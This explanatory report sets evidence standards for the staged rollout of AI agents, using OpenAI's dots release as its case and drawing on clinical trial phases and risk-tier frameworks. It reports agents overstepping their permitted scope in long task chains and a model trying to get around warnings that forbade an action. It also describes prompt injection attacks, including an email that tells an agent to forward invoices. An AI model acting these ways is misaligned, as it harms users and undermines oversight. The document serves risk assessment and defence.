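# Evidence standards for the staged rollout of AI agents

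## What a staged rollout is and what its evidence must show

In a staged rollout, a developer releases a product to successively larger groups of users, deciding before each expansion whether it knows enough to go ahead. Software companies have worked this way for decades, mainly to catch faults while few people can run into them. The stakes are higher with AI agents, which are AI systems that can take actions through tools such as email, a browser or a payment account, as well as answer questions. A user can disregard a chatbot's wrong answer, but if an agent pays the wrong merchant, somebody has to get the money back. Developers often open an agent to their own staff first, then to a pilot group, then to everyone.

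### How OpenAI released its dots

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI took an agent from its most expensive plans to a mass-market one in 64 days. The agent, which OpenAI calls a "dot", has its own cloud computer and keeps working between conversations. It can watch a user's internet bill for price rises or, with the user's agreement, ask for a refund when a television they bought last month becomes cheaper. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), the rollout began on 29 September with adult subscribers to the Pro and Business Premium plans, though Pro subscribers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK had to wait. Large organisations could try dots as a beta that was off by default.

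In November, OpenAI tested dots with selected subscribers to Plus, which costs $20 a month, compared with $100 or more for Pro (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*). On 2 December, the company opened dots to Plus subscribers worldwide and lifted the European exclusion (OpenAI, *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*).

OpenAI's help page, *Getting started with your dot*, says that dots are on by default for large organisations from 18 November 2026 unless an administrator opts out. The company's 2 December announcement already lists them as on by default for Enterprise customers. Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, gave the date as 13 January 2027, apparently confusing it with the start of billing. The technology blog Digital Matters checked the help page on 16 and 19 November and found that OpenAI had moved the first charge to 14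 January but had not changed the default date (*ChatGPT Dots Billing Moves to January 14, 2027 for Enterprise*, 2026). Each employee still has to create a dot, so "on by default" means that staff may start using one without anybody in the organisation having decided that they should.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Ortiz that the company started with a limited release because dots need a lot of computing power and because it would help the company and its users learn how people actually use them. According to the same account, the release came later in Europe because regulatory approvals took extra time. In December, OpenAI said it was expanding access because its models had become efficient enough to be cheap to run for people on a cheaper plan. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company also told reporters that work with Pro users had helped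 make dots "even more reliable".

The word "reliable" is the closest any of this comes to a safety reason, and no figure was given for it. The performance figure in Forlini's account is about cost. On harder everyday tasks, the newer model GPT-6.2 Sol costs about a seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra, the model that dots launched with. OpenAI measured this on LifeVal, its own test of chores such as ordering groceries and booking classes.

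There is also no sign that OpenAI published safety results from the pilot before it widened access. Forlini, Keverenge and Ortiz all covered the December release, but none of them reports a count of mistaken purchases or misdirected emails, or the total number of actions needed to turn such a count into a rate. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes safeguards such as a separate check before a dot acts, but it is dated 29 September, the day the pilot began, so it cannot contain the pilot's results. OpenAI may well have such results internally, since its *How we think about safety and alignment* describes assessing its systems both before and after deployment. Outsiders have very little evidence for judging whether nine weeks with Pro users justified the move to Plus.

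OpenAI had already used staged release in 2019, when it published its text generator GPT-2 in four steps between February and November, starting with the smallest version. It said it held back the largest version because of the risk of misuse. Those stages were model sizes, each open to anyone, whereas the stages of an agent's rollout are mostly groups of users.

### Stages, gates and scope

A *stage* is a period in which a fixed version of the agent, with fixed powers, is open to a fixed group of users. A *gate* is the decision the developer makes between one stage and the next, using criteria it wrote down beforehand. The agent's *scope* is what it may do, for whom, at what volume, within what limits and with what human approval. A *pilot* is a stage in which a limited group of real users use the agent for their own real tasks. An agent has reached *population scale* when it is open to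 everyone the developer means to serve.

By these definitions the 64 days with dots were several stages run together. On 28 October OpenAI began letting Pro users in the US text their dots. On 13 November, according to OpenAI's *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026), the Filipino-language edition of its release notes, it began giving US Pro subscribers ChatGPT Wallet, which lets a dot pay at checkout. The user checks the merchant, items, total and card, then authorises the purchase by face or fingerprint. US Plus subscribers got the wallet 19 days later. Also in November, Forlini reported, OpenAI started sending some of the dots' tasks to models that use less computing power than GPT-6 Astra. So whatever OpenAI learned in October about how dots run errands, it learned before they had a wallet and before some of their tasks went to other models. The volume of use may also mislead, because dots did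 not count towards subscribers' usage allowances for the first month.

A developer that finds a fault during a pilot should fix it promptly, but changing the agent makes some of the earlier evidence less useful. Three weeks without incident before a change are still evidence about the parts of the agent that the change left alone, but they provide almost no evidence about a power the agent did not yet have. A developer could reasonably treat a small repair as part of the same stage and a new power, such as making payments, as the start of another stage with its own gate.

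It is unclear whether OpenAI had gates in this sense for dots. Cheaper computing is a good condition for expansion, but it shows only whether the company can afford more users. To set a criterion for harm, the company would have to specify the harm and the highest rate of it that it would accept, both before seeing the results.

### What medicine has to offer

Medicine has dealt with versions of this problem for much longer than the software industry, and three of its fields are useful here.

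Phased clinical trials are designed to expose few people to a drug when least is known about its risks. Researchers typically give a new drug to dozens of volunteers, then to perhaps a few hundred patients, then to hundreds or thousands, and stop if the harm is too great. Regulators keep collecting reports after approval because a side effect that occurs in one patient in 50,000 will probably not appear in a trial of 3,000. Several writers have adapted these phases to AI, and their frameworks are relevant to setting the standard of evidence for each stage of a rollout.

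Implementation science is the study of why things that work in trials succeed or fail in ordinary use. Ordinary users are busier and less attentive than trained trial staff. When an approval screen appears before a purchase, for example, people in a test may read the merchant's name and the total each time. After two months of correct purchases, they may simply tap. The safeguard would then have stopped working even though its code had not changed, and only a study of everyday use would reveal the failure.

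Health technology assessment is the public appraisal of evidence on whether a medical technology's benefits justify its costs and risks. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence does this for the health service, and it can turn down a drug that regulators have approved as safe and effective if the benefit looks too small or too uncertain for the price. By the same reasoning, a harmless pilot does not by itself justify expanding an agent's rollout. Someone must also show what users gain and ask whether better evidence would be worth the delay, which economists call a "value of information" question.

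An important difference between agents and medicines is that people try to turn agents against their users. The developer of an agent therefore needs evidence from attacks as well as from ordinary use, while a trial of a blood-pressure pill can do without a simulated attacker.

### Two kinds of evidence

Adversarial testing, or red teaming, is when people or programs try to make the agent do harm. Much of it concerns prompt injection, which OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) defines as "instructions placed in external content" that try to make the model do something the user did not ask for. For example, an email that looks like a delivery notice might contain an instruction to forward the user's last ten invoices to a stranger. OpenAI says the most effective real-world attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, in which an attacker gives people a plausible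 reason to comply. A test that used only crude commands to ignore all previous instructions would therefore make the agent look safer than it is.

Adversarial tests show whether someone can deliberately make the agent do harm, and how hard they have to try. The result is usually the share of attempted attacks that succeeded. This share doesn't predict how often users will be harmed, because the testers chose how often to attack and which attacks to use. If an agent falls for 2% of attacks, the danger ranges from remote for people who never encounter an attack to serious for people who encounter one every day.

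Observational pilot data are records of what happened when real users used the agent, with no attempt to provoke failure. They show a developer how often users were harmed under the pilot's conditions. This is naturally summarized as a *harm rate*, the number of harmful events divided by a stated unit of exposure, such as actions, sessions or user-months. Pilot data also capture mundane errors that testers focused on attackers may never look for, such as ordering the wrong shoe size, booking a hotel for the wrong weekend or copying a private remark into a reply to the whole office. However, the data reflect only the attacks that occurred during the pilot, and criminals have little reason to design a fraud around an agent until it has millions of users rather than a few thousand.

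### What a clean pilot can rule out

Suppose a company has built an agent that reads its users' email and makes purchases for them. In a pilot with 10,000 users, the agent takes five actions a day for each user over 28 days, or 1.4 million actions in total. The company then proposes to open the agent to 10 million users. At the same rate per user, the agent would take 50 million actions a day and match the pilot's total in about forty minutes.

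Say that the pilot ended without a single harmful event. The harm rate in the pilot is then zero, but the agent's underlying rate need not be, since a rare event can easily fail to turn up in a limited number of tries. Statisticians have a simple way to work out how large the underlying rate could still be. Let p be the probability that any one action does harm, and assume that p is the same for every action and that the actions are independent of one another. One action is harmless with probability 1 − p, and n actions in a row are all harmless with probability (1 − p)^n. Now look for the value of p at which a clean run would be a stroke of luck, with only a 5% chance of happening:

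(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3.0. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p. So n × p is about 3, and

p ≈ 3/n

By the *rule of three*, if no event occurs in n independent trials, the 95% upper bound on its rate is about 3/n. If the true rate were higher than that bound, a pilot of n trials would have less than a 5% chance of producing no events.

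For the invented agent, n is 1.4 million, so the bound is about 2.1 harmful actions per million. At 50 million actions a day, that rate would produce about 107 harmful actions a day, or 3,000 over four weeks. The total also follows from the size of the pilot. A pilot with no harmful actions cannot rule out a rate that would produce three on average, and the full release is a thousand times larger, so 3,000 harmful actions cannot be ruled out over the same 28 days.

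The figure of 107 a day is an upper bound, and the true number could be far lower, even zero. How much it should worry the company depends on what the harmful actions are, because a hundred emptied bank accounts would be far more serious than a hundred duplicate orders of washing powder, which would be a nuisance for customer service.

The ceiling also depends on assumptions that are questionable for an agent. It assumes that failures are independent, but a single malicious email sent to thousands of users on the same morning would tend to make the agent fail for many of them at once. It assumes that somebody would have noticed each harmful event, which is doubtful for a leaked message that the user never sees. It also assumes that p stays the same after the release, but p depends partly on how many people are attacking the agent, and that number is likely to rise once they can target 10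 million inboxes.

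## Setting the agent's permitted scope and the bar for each stage

Before gathering evidence for a gate, a developer has to write down the specific claim that the evidence should support. For example, the claim could be that the agent will order the wrong thing less than once in 100 user-months if it asks before each purchase and spends no more than $50 at a time. A pilot could prove that claim false, and the developer would know what to count, whereas "the agent is safe" is too vague to test.

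### What the claim has to specify

Srivastava (2026), in *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?*, divides scope into six parts:

- **Authority:** whether the system only recommends, acts once a person approves, acts alone up to a cap, or acts alone with no cap.
- **Human approval:** whether a person checks every action, a sample of them or none.
- **Limits:** the largest transaction the system may make.
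- **Volume:** how many actions it takes in a day.
- **Environment:** the systems and websites it works in.
- **Population:** the people its actions affect.

For Srivastava, the decision is whether to approve a use of AI at a particular scope, so a company might let an agent recommend refunds but not issue them.

The part about human approval needs to be as precise as the rest. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) define their claim by an agent, a type of work, a rule for sending cases to a person, and a target for how often the agent and person together must be right. They choose the cheapest rule that meets the target on one set of cases, then test it unchanged on cases they held back, because it might have met the target on the first set by chance.

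They tried this on 16 agent systems and 750 questions about patient records, such as whether someone in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Alone, GPT-5.4 answered 72.8% correctly and Sonnet 5 answered 72.5%. Reaching 76% required people to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. An agent needs less review when it is easier to tell which of its answers are likely to be wrong, and its accuracy alone does not show how easy that is. The 76% target is only a few points above the agents' unaided accuracy, so the result gives little idea of how much review a 99% target would require.

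### When evidence carries over

Srivastava's central rule is that evidence gathered at a lower level of authority, or under closer supervision, must never be assumed to hold at a higher level or under looser supervision. For example, suppose one in every 1,000 purchases an agent proposes is wrong, and its user catches nine out of ten of these. The pilot's records will show one wrong purchase per 10,000 proposals. If the developer then removes the approval step, the rate rises tenfold, even though the agent hasn't changed.

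A developer that had logged the refused purchases could have predicted this, and such logs are a good guide to what to test next. Srivastava would still require a new measurement, which seems right, because people behave differently when they no longer have to check the agent's actions. They may give vaguer instructions or leave the agent running for weeks.

The rule is less strict for limits and volume. Evidence may carry over to a larger scope if the developer states the assumption, justifies it, evaluates it and stays within set caps. In Srivastava's prototype, volume can grow at most sixfold on the old evidence, and the spending limit cannot grow at all. A safeguard test expires after 180 days, and a newer failure cancels an older pass. Srivastava ran the prototype on made-up data for a system that had qualified to expand. When the volume was raised tenfold, or the limit was raised from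 $500 to $1,000, the decision changed from expansion to a longer pilot. When only a sample of the system's work was checked instead of every item, the decision was to rework the design. Srivastava acknowledges that these numbers are prototype policy, and no organisation has yet shown that a sixfold cap is better than a fourfold or tenfold one.

Even an arbitrary cap changes a rollout a good deal. The hypothetical shopping agent in the previous section was to expand a thousandfold, from 10,000 users to 10 million. Under a sixfold cap, it would expand to 60,000 users, then 360,000, then 2.16 million, and finally 10 million. If each stage lasted 28 days without a harmful action, the developer could rule out more than 18 harmful actions in the next stage. If it expanded in a single step, it could only rule out more than 3,000. The cap would add three stages, or 12 weeks, to the rollout.

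### The dots release of 2 December

With this release, OpenAI changed several parts of its dots' scope at once. Ortiz reports that the company brought in new users and countries, gave US Plus subscribers the wallet, and let dots sign in to websites using ChatGPT's own password manager or 1Password.

The wallet already had a 19-day record with US Pro subscribers, and OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) promises a security check for every purchase. Under Srivastava's rule, OpenAI could use those 19 days as evidence for giving more people the same power with the same check. But it would also need some reason to think that Plus subscribers read the checkout screen as carefully as Pro subscribers do.

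Signing in to websites had a much thinner record. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) dates the feature to 2 December, though some people may have had it a little earlier, since Dent's *1Password will let you hand your data security over* (2026) reported in October that 1Password was opening up to AI agents. Each purchase needs its own approval, but according to Xcelcor, once the user approves a sign-in, the dot stays signed in until the session expires or the user clears the cookies. One approval may therefore cover many actions on the site. Unless the dot asks again before anything important, those actions have less supervision than a purchase, and a good record with the wallet is not evidence about them.

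A more cautious developer would have given Plus subscribers the existing powers while it tested sign-in with Pro subscribers. That would also have made faults easier to trace. If complaints about dots rose in December, OpenAI would have to work out whether the new users, the new countries or the new power had caused the increase. But splitting the release would have made people wait longer for a useful feature.

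Some of the changes may have made dots safer. The new app has a view where users can watch, stop or redirect a dot's work, though it protects only users who check it. Ortiz also reports that dots will get their own email addresses so that users can forward messages to them. If strangers can also write to those addresses, the environment part of the scope will have changed, because an attacker could reach the dot without going through the user's inbox.

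### Phases borrowed from drug trials

Medicine already tests claims of this kind in a set order, and several writers have adapted that order to AI. In *Evaluating artificial intelligence in medicine*, Park, Jackson and colleagues (2020) set out five phases for evaluating software that informs clinical decisions.

| Phase | What researchers test | On whom | What permits the next phase |
|---|---|---|---|
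| 0 | User needs, data quality and accuracy | Recorded data, and future users at work | Sound data, then accuracy judged against human performance |
| 1 | The balance between false alarms and misses; whether users understand the output | Participants working through hypothetical cases | No set criterion, though misunderstanding is a warning of harm |
| 2 | Intermediate results, such as following treatment guidelines; unexpected effects | Intended users in a medical setting | Better intermediate results, which justify a larger trial |
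| 3 | Health outcomes and harms | Clinicians with the tool and clinicians without it | Efficacy and safety compared with standard care |
| 4 | Declining performance and new harms | Everyone who uses the tool | Nothing further, but changes can reopen earlier phases |

The last column is the weakest. Park and colleagues explain in detail how to study each phase but give no error rate at which a phase ends. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice*, a review of AI in clinics, comes closer to a gate by recommending an explicit decision to expand, revise or stop. It allows expansion only if the clinic has the evidence of safety, benefit and fit with daily work that it specified in advance.

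A guest column in Clinical Leader (2026) describes another adaptation, by You, Hernandez-Boussard and colleagues, for hospitals that want to deploy AI at scale. Its phases are safety, efficacy, effectiveness and monitoring. In medicine, efficacy means that a treatment works under favourable conditions, and effectiveness means that it works in ordinary practice. The distinction is useful for agents because a developer's own staff know the product's quirks and phrase their requests accordingly. A good month with staff is therefore evidence of efficacy, but evidence of effectiveness has to come from people who have never thought about how the agent works.

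Phase names can also mislead, since an agent that has "passed phase 2" may have faced only friendly users and no attacks. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of research on deployed medical AI, warns that people often cite very different kinds of study as though they supported the same claims about deployment.

The most obvious flaw in the comparison with drugs is that an agent has no dose. The first human trials of a drug establish how much of it is safe, as *Clinical deployment environments* explains. The closest equivalent for an agent is a spending cap, which limits how much money each mistake can lose but doesn't make mistakes rarer or protect against a leaked message.

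A drug also stays the same molecule throughout its trials, while a developer may replace an agent's model halfway through a pilot. Park and colleagues concede that their scheme is weaker for systems that change, because one change may require researchers to repeat several phases at once.

The clinical phases also include no test against attackers, so a developer that borrows them has to add attack tests at every gate. The closest parallel in Park and colleagues' account is antibiotic resistance, which can make a good drug fail years after approval. Unlike bacteria, criminals can plan, so one who finds a weakness during the pilot can wait until the full release to exploit it.

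### More evidence for worse harms

The phases give an order of testing but not the amount of evidence that a particular risk requires. The *Evidence standards framework for digital health technologies* (2018, last updated in August 2022), from England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), provides a method for this. It sorts products into three tiers by their purpose. Health service buyers can choose whether to use it.

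Tier A is for systems that save money or staff time, such as electronic prescribing that gives no advice about individual patients. Tier B covers messaging apps, symptom diaries and general health information. Tier C is for products that diagnose or treat a condition, or that inform or guide treatment. Of the framework's 21 standards, 17 apply to tier A, 20 to tier B and all 21 to tier C.

NICE requires evidence of effectiveness only for tier C products, and how strong that evidence must be depends on the stakes. A real-world evaluation may be enough for an app that records blood pressure for a doctor to look at later. An app that treats a condition needs at least one high-quality study in which researchers intervene, preferably a randomised trial. NICE accepts less uncertainty where a mistake could cause death or lasting disability.

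NICE also has a shorter list of 16 standards for products entering a programme that will pilot them to gather evidence. It omits proof of effectiveness, evidence from real-world use, the two economic analyses and the check that the product can cope with large numbers of users. It keeps the definition of the product's purpose and population, the level of professional oversight, and a plan for measuring use and performance. This is a sensible model for deciding whether an agent can enter a pilot, because it requires the developer to plan how to gather evidence without requiring results that only a pilot can produce.

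NICE's tiers need adjusting for agents, because an app that measures blood pressure has one purpose, while an agent that reads email and shops has hundreds, some trivial and some dangerous. It makes more sense to sort the agent's possible harms by how severe they are and how easily they can be reversed, then give each power the tier of the worst harm it can cause. Srivastava similarly rates consequences by the worst of three scores, for severity, spread and difficulty of recovery, so a minor mistake still scores high if it affects thousands of people at once.

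For an agent, tier A might cover mistakes that the user can undo in a minute, such as a misfiled email. A short pilot would be enough evidence for those. Tier B would cover mistakes that take money or effort to fix, such as a wrong order, and the pilot would have to be large enough to measure how often they happen. Tier C would cover severe losses and mistakes that nobody can undo, such as sending a medical letter to a stranger. These should be so rare that few pilots could measure how often they happen, so the developer would also need attack tests and hard limits on what the agent can do.

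### Four harms and a ceiling for each

The framework sets no numerical ceiling for harm, so a developer has to choose its own. One way is to decide how many cases of each harm would be tolerable in a month at full release, then divide by the number of users. The table does this with illustrative ceilings for the invented agent, which will have 10 million users at full release. A month is 28 days, so the pilot of 10,000 people amounts to 10,000 user-months.

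| Harm | Tier | Highest tolerable rate | Cases at full release | What a pilot with no cases would show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong or duplicate order | B | 1 in 100 user-months | 100,000 a month | Under 3 in 10,000, which is ample |
| Private message sent to the wrong person | C | 1 in 10,000 user-months | 1,000 a month | Under 3 in 10,000, three times too high |
| Payment to a fraudster | C | 1 in 1 million user-months | 10 a month | Under 3 in 10,000, 300 times too high |
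| One attack that takes data from over 100 inboxes | C | 1 in 10 years of operation | 1 in 10 years | Under about 39 a year, which is almost useless |

At the first ceiling, a typical user would get a wrong order about once every eight years. That seems tolerable, though it would also mean handling 100,000 returns a month. The last harm needs a different unit because a single attack would affect many users at once, so counting user-months would greatly overstate the evidence from 28 days of observation.

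A company might prefer to set its ceilings by cost. Srivastava does something like this by limiting the expected loss per year. The maximum rate is then

highest tolerable rate = yearly loss limit ÷ (exposure per year × loss per case)

Suppose the company will accept $5.2 million a year in fraud and the average fraud costs $400. That allows 13,000 frauds a year. With 10 million users and 13 months of 28 days, exposure is 130 million user-months a year, so the ceiling is 1 fraud per 10,000 user-months. This is a hundred times looser than the ceiling in the table. The gap is a reason not to rely on cost alone, because the company's refund bill leaves out users' distress, the time they spend on the phone to the bank, and unreported frauds.

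### The gate table

Once the developer has set the scope and the ceilings, it can write out its gates. In this version, the user approves every purchase and no purchase exceeds $50.

| Stage to open | Claim | Required evidence | Threshold | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, 500 people | The agent keeps to its scope | 3,000 recorded tasks with no power to act; attack tests | No action outside its scope | Engineering lead; security lead can veto |
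| Pilot, 10,000 users | People catch wrong orders at the approval screen | Staff use, with wrong orders planted among the real ones | Staff refuse 59 out of 59 | Product lead; security lead can veto |
| 60,000 users | Wrong orders are rarer than 1 in 100 user-months | 28 days of pilot records; new attack tests | At most 83 wrong orders; no misdirected messages or fraud | Release committee |
| 360,000 users | Misdirected messages are rarer than 1 in 10,000 user-months | 28 days of records from 60,000 users; new attack tests | At most one misdirected message; no fraud | Release committee |
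| Everyone, after a stage of 2.16 million | Fraud is rarer than 1 in 1 million user-months | Records from all stages; new attack tests | No fraud in 3 million user-months | Company board, after outside review |

Most of the thresholds come from the same reasoning as the rule of three. In the pilot, a rate of 1 in 100 would produce 100 wrong orders on average. An agent whose true rate was over the ceiling could easily produce a count just under 100, so the threshold is set at 83. If the true rate were 1 in 100 or worse, the pilot would have less than a 5% chance of producing 83 or fewer wrong orders. The same calculation allows one misdirected message among 60,000 users. Srivastava calculates that catching 59 out of 59 planted orders shows, with 95% confidence, that reviewers catch at least 95%. This result applies only to the kinds of mistake the developer planted, and to staff, who may be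 more alert than customers.

The four stages from the pilot to 2.16 million users add up to 2.59 million user-months, just short of the 3 million the developer needs to meet the fraud threshold. It could make up the difference by keeping the last stage open for another week. But it can add the stages together only if the agent stayed the same and criminals were equally interested in it throughout, and the second condition is unlikely to hold. No threshold in the table covers the mass attack on inboxes, since no realistic period of observation would be long enough. For that risk, the developer has to rely on attack tests and on limits built into the product, such as a block on sending attachments to addresses the user has never written to.

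The decisions move away from the product team as more people are exposed. Park and colleagues advise that developers should ideally not evaluate their own tools, especially in the later phases. Everyone involved has to agree on the table before the staff stage begins. Otherwise, someone with a launch date to meet could see 91 wrong orders and raise the limit to 95.

If the company later wants the agent to buy things without asking, it needs a new table, because the current table's claims about wrong orders and fraud all depend on a person approving each purchase.

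### Changes that void earlier evidence

Medical device makers have a similar problem when they update their software. In the US, the Food and Drug Administration lets a maker submit a *predetermined change control plan* with its application to sell a device. In the plan, the maker describes the changes it expects to make, explains how it will test each one, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the agency authorises the plan, the maker can generally make those changes without a new application, but other significant changes still need the agency's review.

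NICE similarly asks the company and the evaluator to agree on how often the company will update the product, where any retraining data will come from, and how they will notice if performance falls, including among particular groups of people. NICE calls for a new evaluation if the product's purpose changes, or if new functions change its purpose and its classification.

Replacing an agent's model weakens earlier evidence more than any other change. Measured error rates and attack results describe the model that was tested, and a newer model that does better on average may still fail at something the old one handled. Evidence about how people use the approval screen is less affected, though users may pay less attention as the agent improves. The developer should repeat the attack tests and the recorded tasks, then return to a small group of users.

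Adding a tool invalidates the evidence about everything the tool can reach, and some of the evidence about the older tools. An agent that can only read email can do little with a fraudulent invoice. Once it can also make payments, the same invoice may cost the user money. Months of safe email reading are therefore much weaker evidence than they seem, and the new tool needs its own gate.

Changes to the developer's instructions to the agent are harder to judge. Correcting a shop's name is probably harmless, but a line telling the agent to "avoid bothering the user with unnecessary questions" could weaken every approval step in the product. The developer can run a fixed set of tests after each edit and keep the old evidence if the results hold. Any edit, however short, that affects when the agent asks for approval should count as a change of scope.

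A change plan for the shopping agent might therefore allow its developer to install a newer version of the same model if it passes all 3,000 recorded tasks, resists attacks at least as well as the old one and spends a week with 10,000 users before anyone else gets it. The plan should also require the developer to keep the old version ready to restore within hours. Such a plan covers only changes that the developer can foresee. It does not cover a shop redesigning its checkout page or attackers finding a new method, and either can make evidence out of date even if the developer has changed nothing. Srivastava's 180-day limit on tests of safeguards helps with this, although six months may be too long for an agent under active attack.

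## Testing the agent under attack before the pilot

The gate table requires attack tests before even the developer's own staff can use the shopping agent. The developer also has to specify how strong the attackers will be, because it could get almost any result it wanted by choosing weak or strong ones.

### Fixed attacks, adaptive attackers and people

The cheapest method is a fixed set of attacks, such as 500 malicious emails written in advance, which the developer runs against every version of the agent. Using the same attacks each time lets the developer compare versions. But the developer also adjusts the agent between versions, and the agent may eventually resist those 500 emails without resisting a new one that words the same request differently.

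An adaptive attacker sees how the agent responds and adjusts the next attempt. The attacker is often another AI model, which can make thousands of attempts overnight. Human testers are slower and cost more, but Anthropic, which develops Claude, wrote in November 2025 that people "consistently outperform automated systems at discovering creative attack vectors".

An attack success rate means little without the number of attempts. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of working, an attacker succeeds about 10% of the time with 10 tries and 63% of the time with 100. Emails cost almost nothing, so a criminal can easily send 100. A useful report gives the share of targets that attackers broke within 1, 10 and 100 attempts, and describes what the attackers knew about the agent.

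Testers also have to decide what counts as a successful attack. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) compares eight automatic scorers on the same answers from chatbots under attack. For the model Llama-3, one scorer counted 1.9% of answers as successful attacks and another counted 7.7%, while a human judge counted 5.0%. Most of the answers that made up the 7.7% were refusals, many of them to requests about bombs and other weapons. Agents are somewhat easier to score because a tester can check whether money was transferred or a message was sent. But the tester still has to decide how to score an agent that prepares a fraudulent payment and then asks the user to approve it.

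### OpenAI's attacks on dots

When dots launched in September, OpenAI published the results of its own tests. The automated attacker was GPT-Red, which OpenAI built to generate attacks. OpenAI gave it the dots' rules for asking permission, the task details and descriptions of the tools, which is more than most criminals would know.

In the bulk test, each run sent a dot 500 simulated emails, 166 of which were attacks meant to make the dot disclose private information, forward mail or divert a payment. Over 100 runs, the dots received 16,600 attack emails, and OpenAI scored none as successful. In the runs that OpenAI staff inspected, dots commonly flagged suspicious requests and notified or asked the user.

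In the adaptive test, GPT-Red worked on one email at a time, rewriting it after seeing how the dot responded and which tools the dot had used. GPT-Red made 2,638 attempts in 100 chains, about 26 per chain, and again none succeeded.

By the rule of three, no successful attacks in 16,600 emails gives an upper bound on the success rate of about 0.018% per email, or 1 in 5,500, and none in 100 runs gives about 3% per run. The per-email bound is valid only if the emails were independent trials, and they probably weren't. All 166 attacks in a run went to the same dot, which was doing the same job and had already seen the earlier mail. A dot that has just flagged a fake invoice may be warier of the next one, which would make the later attacks a weaker test than the first. And if the user's instructions in one run were loose enough for one attack to work, several others might have worked too.

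Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, recommends a correction from survey statistics called the *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of trials in each cluster, and ρ (rho) is how closely the results within a cluster resemble each other, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they are always the same. Dividing the number of trials by the design effect gives roughly the number of independent trials they count as. With 166 emails per run and a ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 17.5, so the 16,600 emails count as about 950 independent ones and the bound rises to about 0.3%. If ρ is 1, they count as only 100. Since no attack succeeded, ρ cannot be estimated from the results, and the bound of 3% per run is safer to quote.

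The mix of emails was also unusual, since a third of each inbox consisted of attacks. A dot might be less suspicious of a single malicious email among 2,000 ordinary ones. The adaptive test is better in this respect because each attempt went to a dot that had seen none of the earlier attacks. However, its 2,638 attempts are not independent either, because GPT-Red based each one on the last.

Human testers from inside and outside OpenAI had more success. They posed as co-workers, online marketplaces and other agents in realistic workplaces filled with invented data. The dots resisted malicious attachments and hidden instructions, and every attempt to get data from an openai.com address to a Gmail address failed. But the testers found weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive information and in when they asked for confirmation. OpenAI changed the confirmation rules and retested some of the scenarios,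 including ones in which the user had told the dot never to ask permission. The changes reduced the problems in the retested scenarios.

OpenAI launched dots with some known vulnerabilities unfixed. It argued that exploiting them usually took a lot of preparation, plus either a very permissive user or advanced techniques across several apps, and that the attacks were often hard to reproduce. This argument is reasonable for a release to a limited group but weaker for a mass release, because a criminal who can email a million dots can profit from an attack that works only occasionally. OpenAI also does not report how many attacks its human testers tried or how many worked, and a gate with a numerical threshold would need both figures.

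All these tests took place before the wallet was added and some tasks were moved to cheaper models, so they covered only part of the product that Plus subscribers received in December.

### Exceeding the scope without an attacker

An agent can also exceed its scope when nobody is attacking it. To test for this, OpenAI ran 49 episodes in which something changed halfway through a task, such as the user withdrawing a permission. Dots passed 45 of them (91.8%), including all 17 in which the permission explicitly changed. OpenAI considers the four failures somewhat ambiguous. The 17 passes are encouraging, but a dot that failed 16% of such episodes would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 17.

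Dots did worse in long sequences of work. OpenAI gave them a first task, then five or ten related tasks, then a final one, all in the same workspace. The limits on what a dot was allowed to do often changed between tasks without the user announcing it, so the dot had to infer them from business records and earlier decisions. OpenAI found no severe violations, but it found moderate ones, such as carrying information between unrelated tasks or editing a shared document, in 8.6% of samples with five intervening tasks and 19.7% with ten.

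If each group of five tasks carried the same 8.6% risk, ten tasks would give a rate of 16.5%. The measured rate is slightly higher, but OpenAI doesn't give the number of samples, and the difference may be chance. If the risk stayed at 8.6% for every five tasks, more than half of dots would overstep at least once in 50 tasks, which could be a few weeks of ordinary use.

The shopping agent's first gate requires 3,000 recorded tasks. The developer should run some of them in long chains, because it will never see failures that build up over time if it runs each task in a fresh session.

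OpenAI also tested how GPT-6 Astra responds to being stopped. The model tried to get around a warning prohibiting an action in 15% to 17% of runs, depending on the settings. It never completed an action that a separate reviewing model had blocked. These tests were artificial, but they suggest that written warnings are much less reliable than blocks the agent can't override, so developers should use such blocks to prevent the worst harms.

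### What a clean result is worth

The more likely an unsafe agent is to pass a test, the less a clean result should reassure the developer. Kaur measures the strength of this evidence with the *likelihood ratio*, the probability of the result if the agent is unsafe divided by its probability if the agent is acceptable. A ratio of 1 means the result is no evidence either way, and a ratio near 0 means it is strong evidence of safety.

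Suppose that an unsafe agent does harm on 0.1% of test prompts and an acceptable one on 0.05%. Kaur considers an agent that does no harm on 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench test set. The unsafe agent has a 59% chance of this result (0.999^520) and the acceptable agent has a 77% chance (0.9995^520). Dividing the first by the second gives a likelihood ratio of 0.77. A developer who initially put the chance that the agent was unsafe at 50% would now put it at 44%.

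Rarer harms require larger tests. If an acceptable agent fails half as often as an unsafe one, and the unsafe one fails on 1% of prompts, it takes 458 prompts without a failure to cut the odds that the tested agent is unsafe tenfold. If the unsafe agent fails once in 10,000 prompts, it takes about 46,000. Kaur uses the term *evidential ceiling* for the most that one result can shift the odds within a given testing budget. With a budget of 100,000 prompts, a test with no failures cuts the odds by less than half if the unsafe agent fails less than about once in 70,000 prompts.

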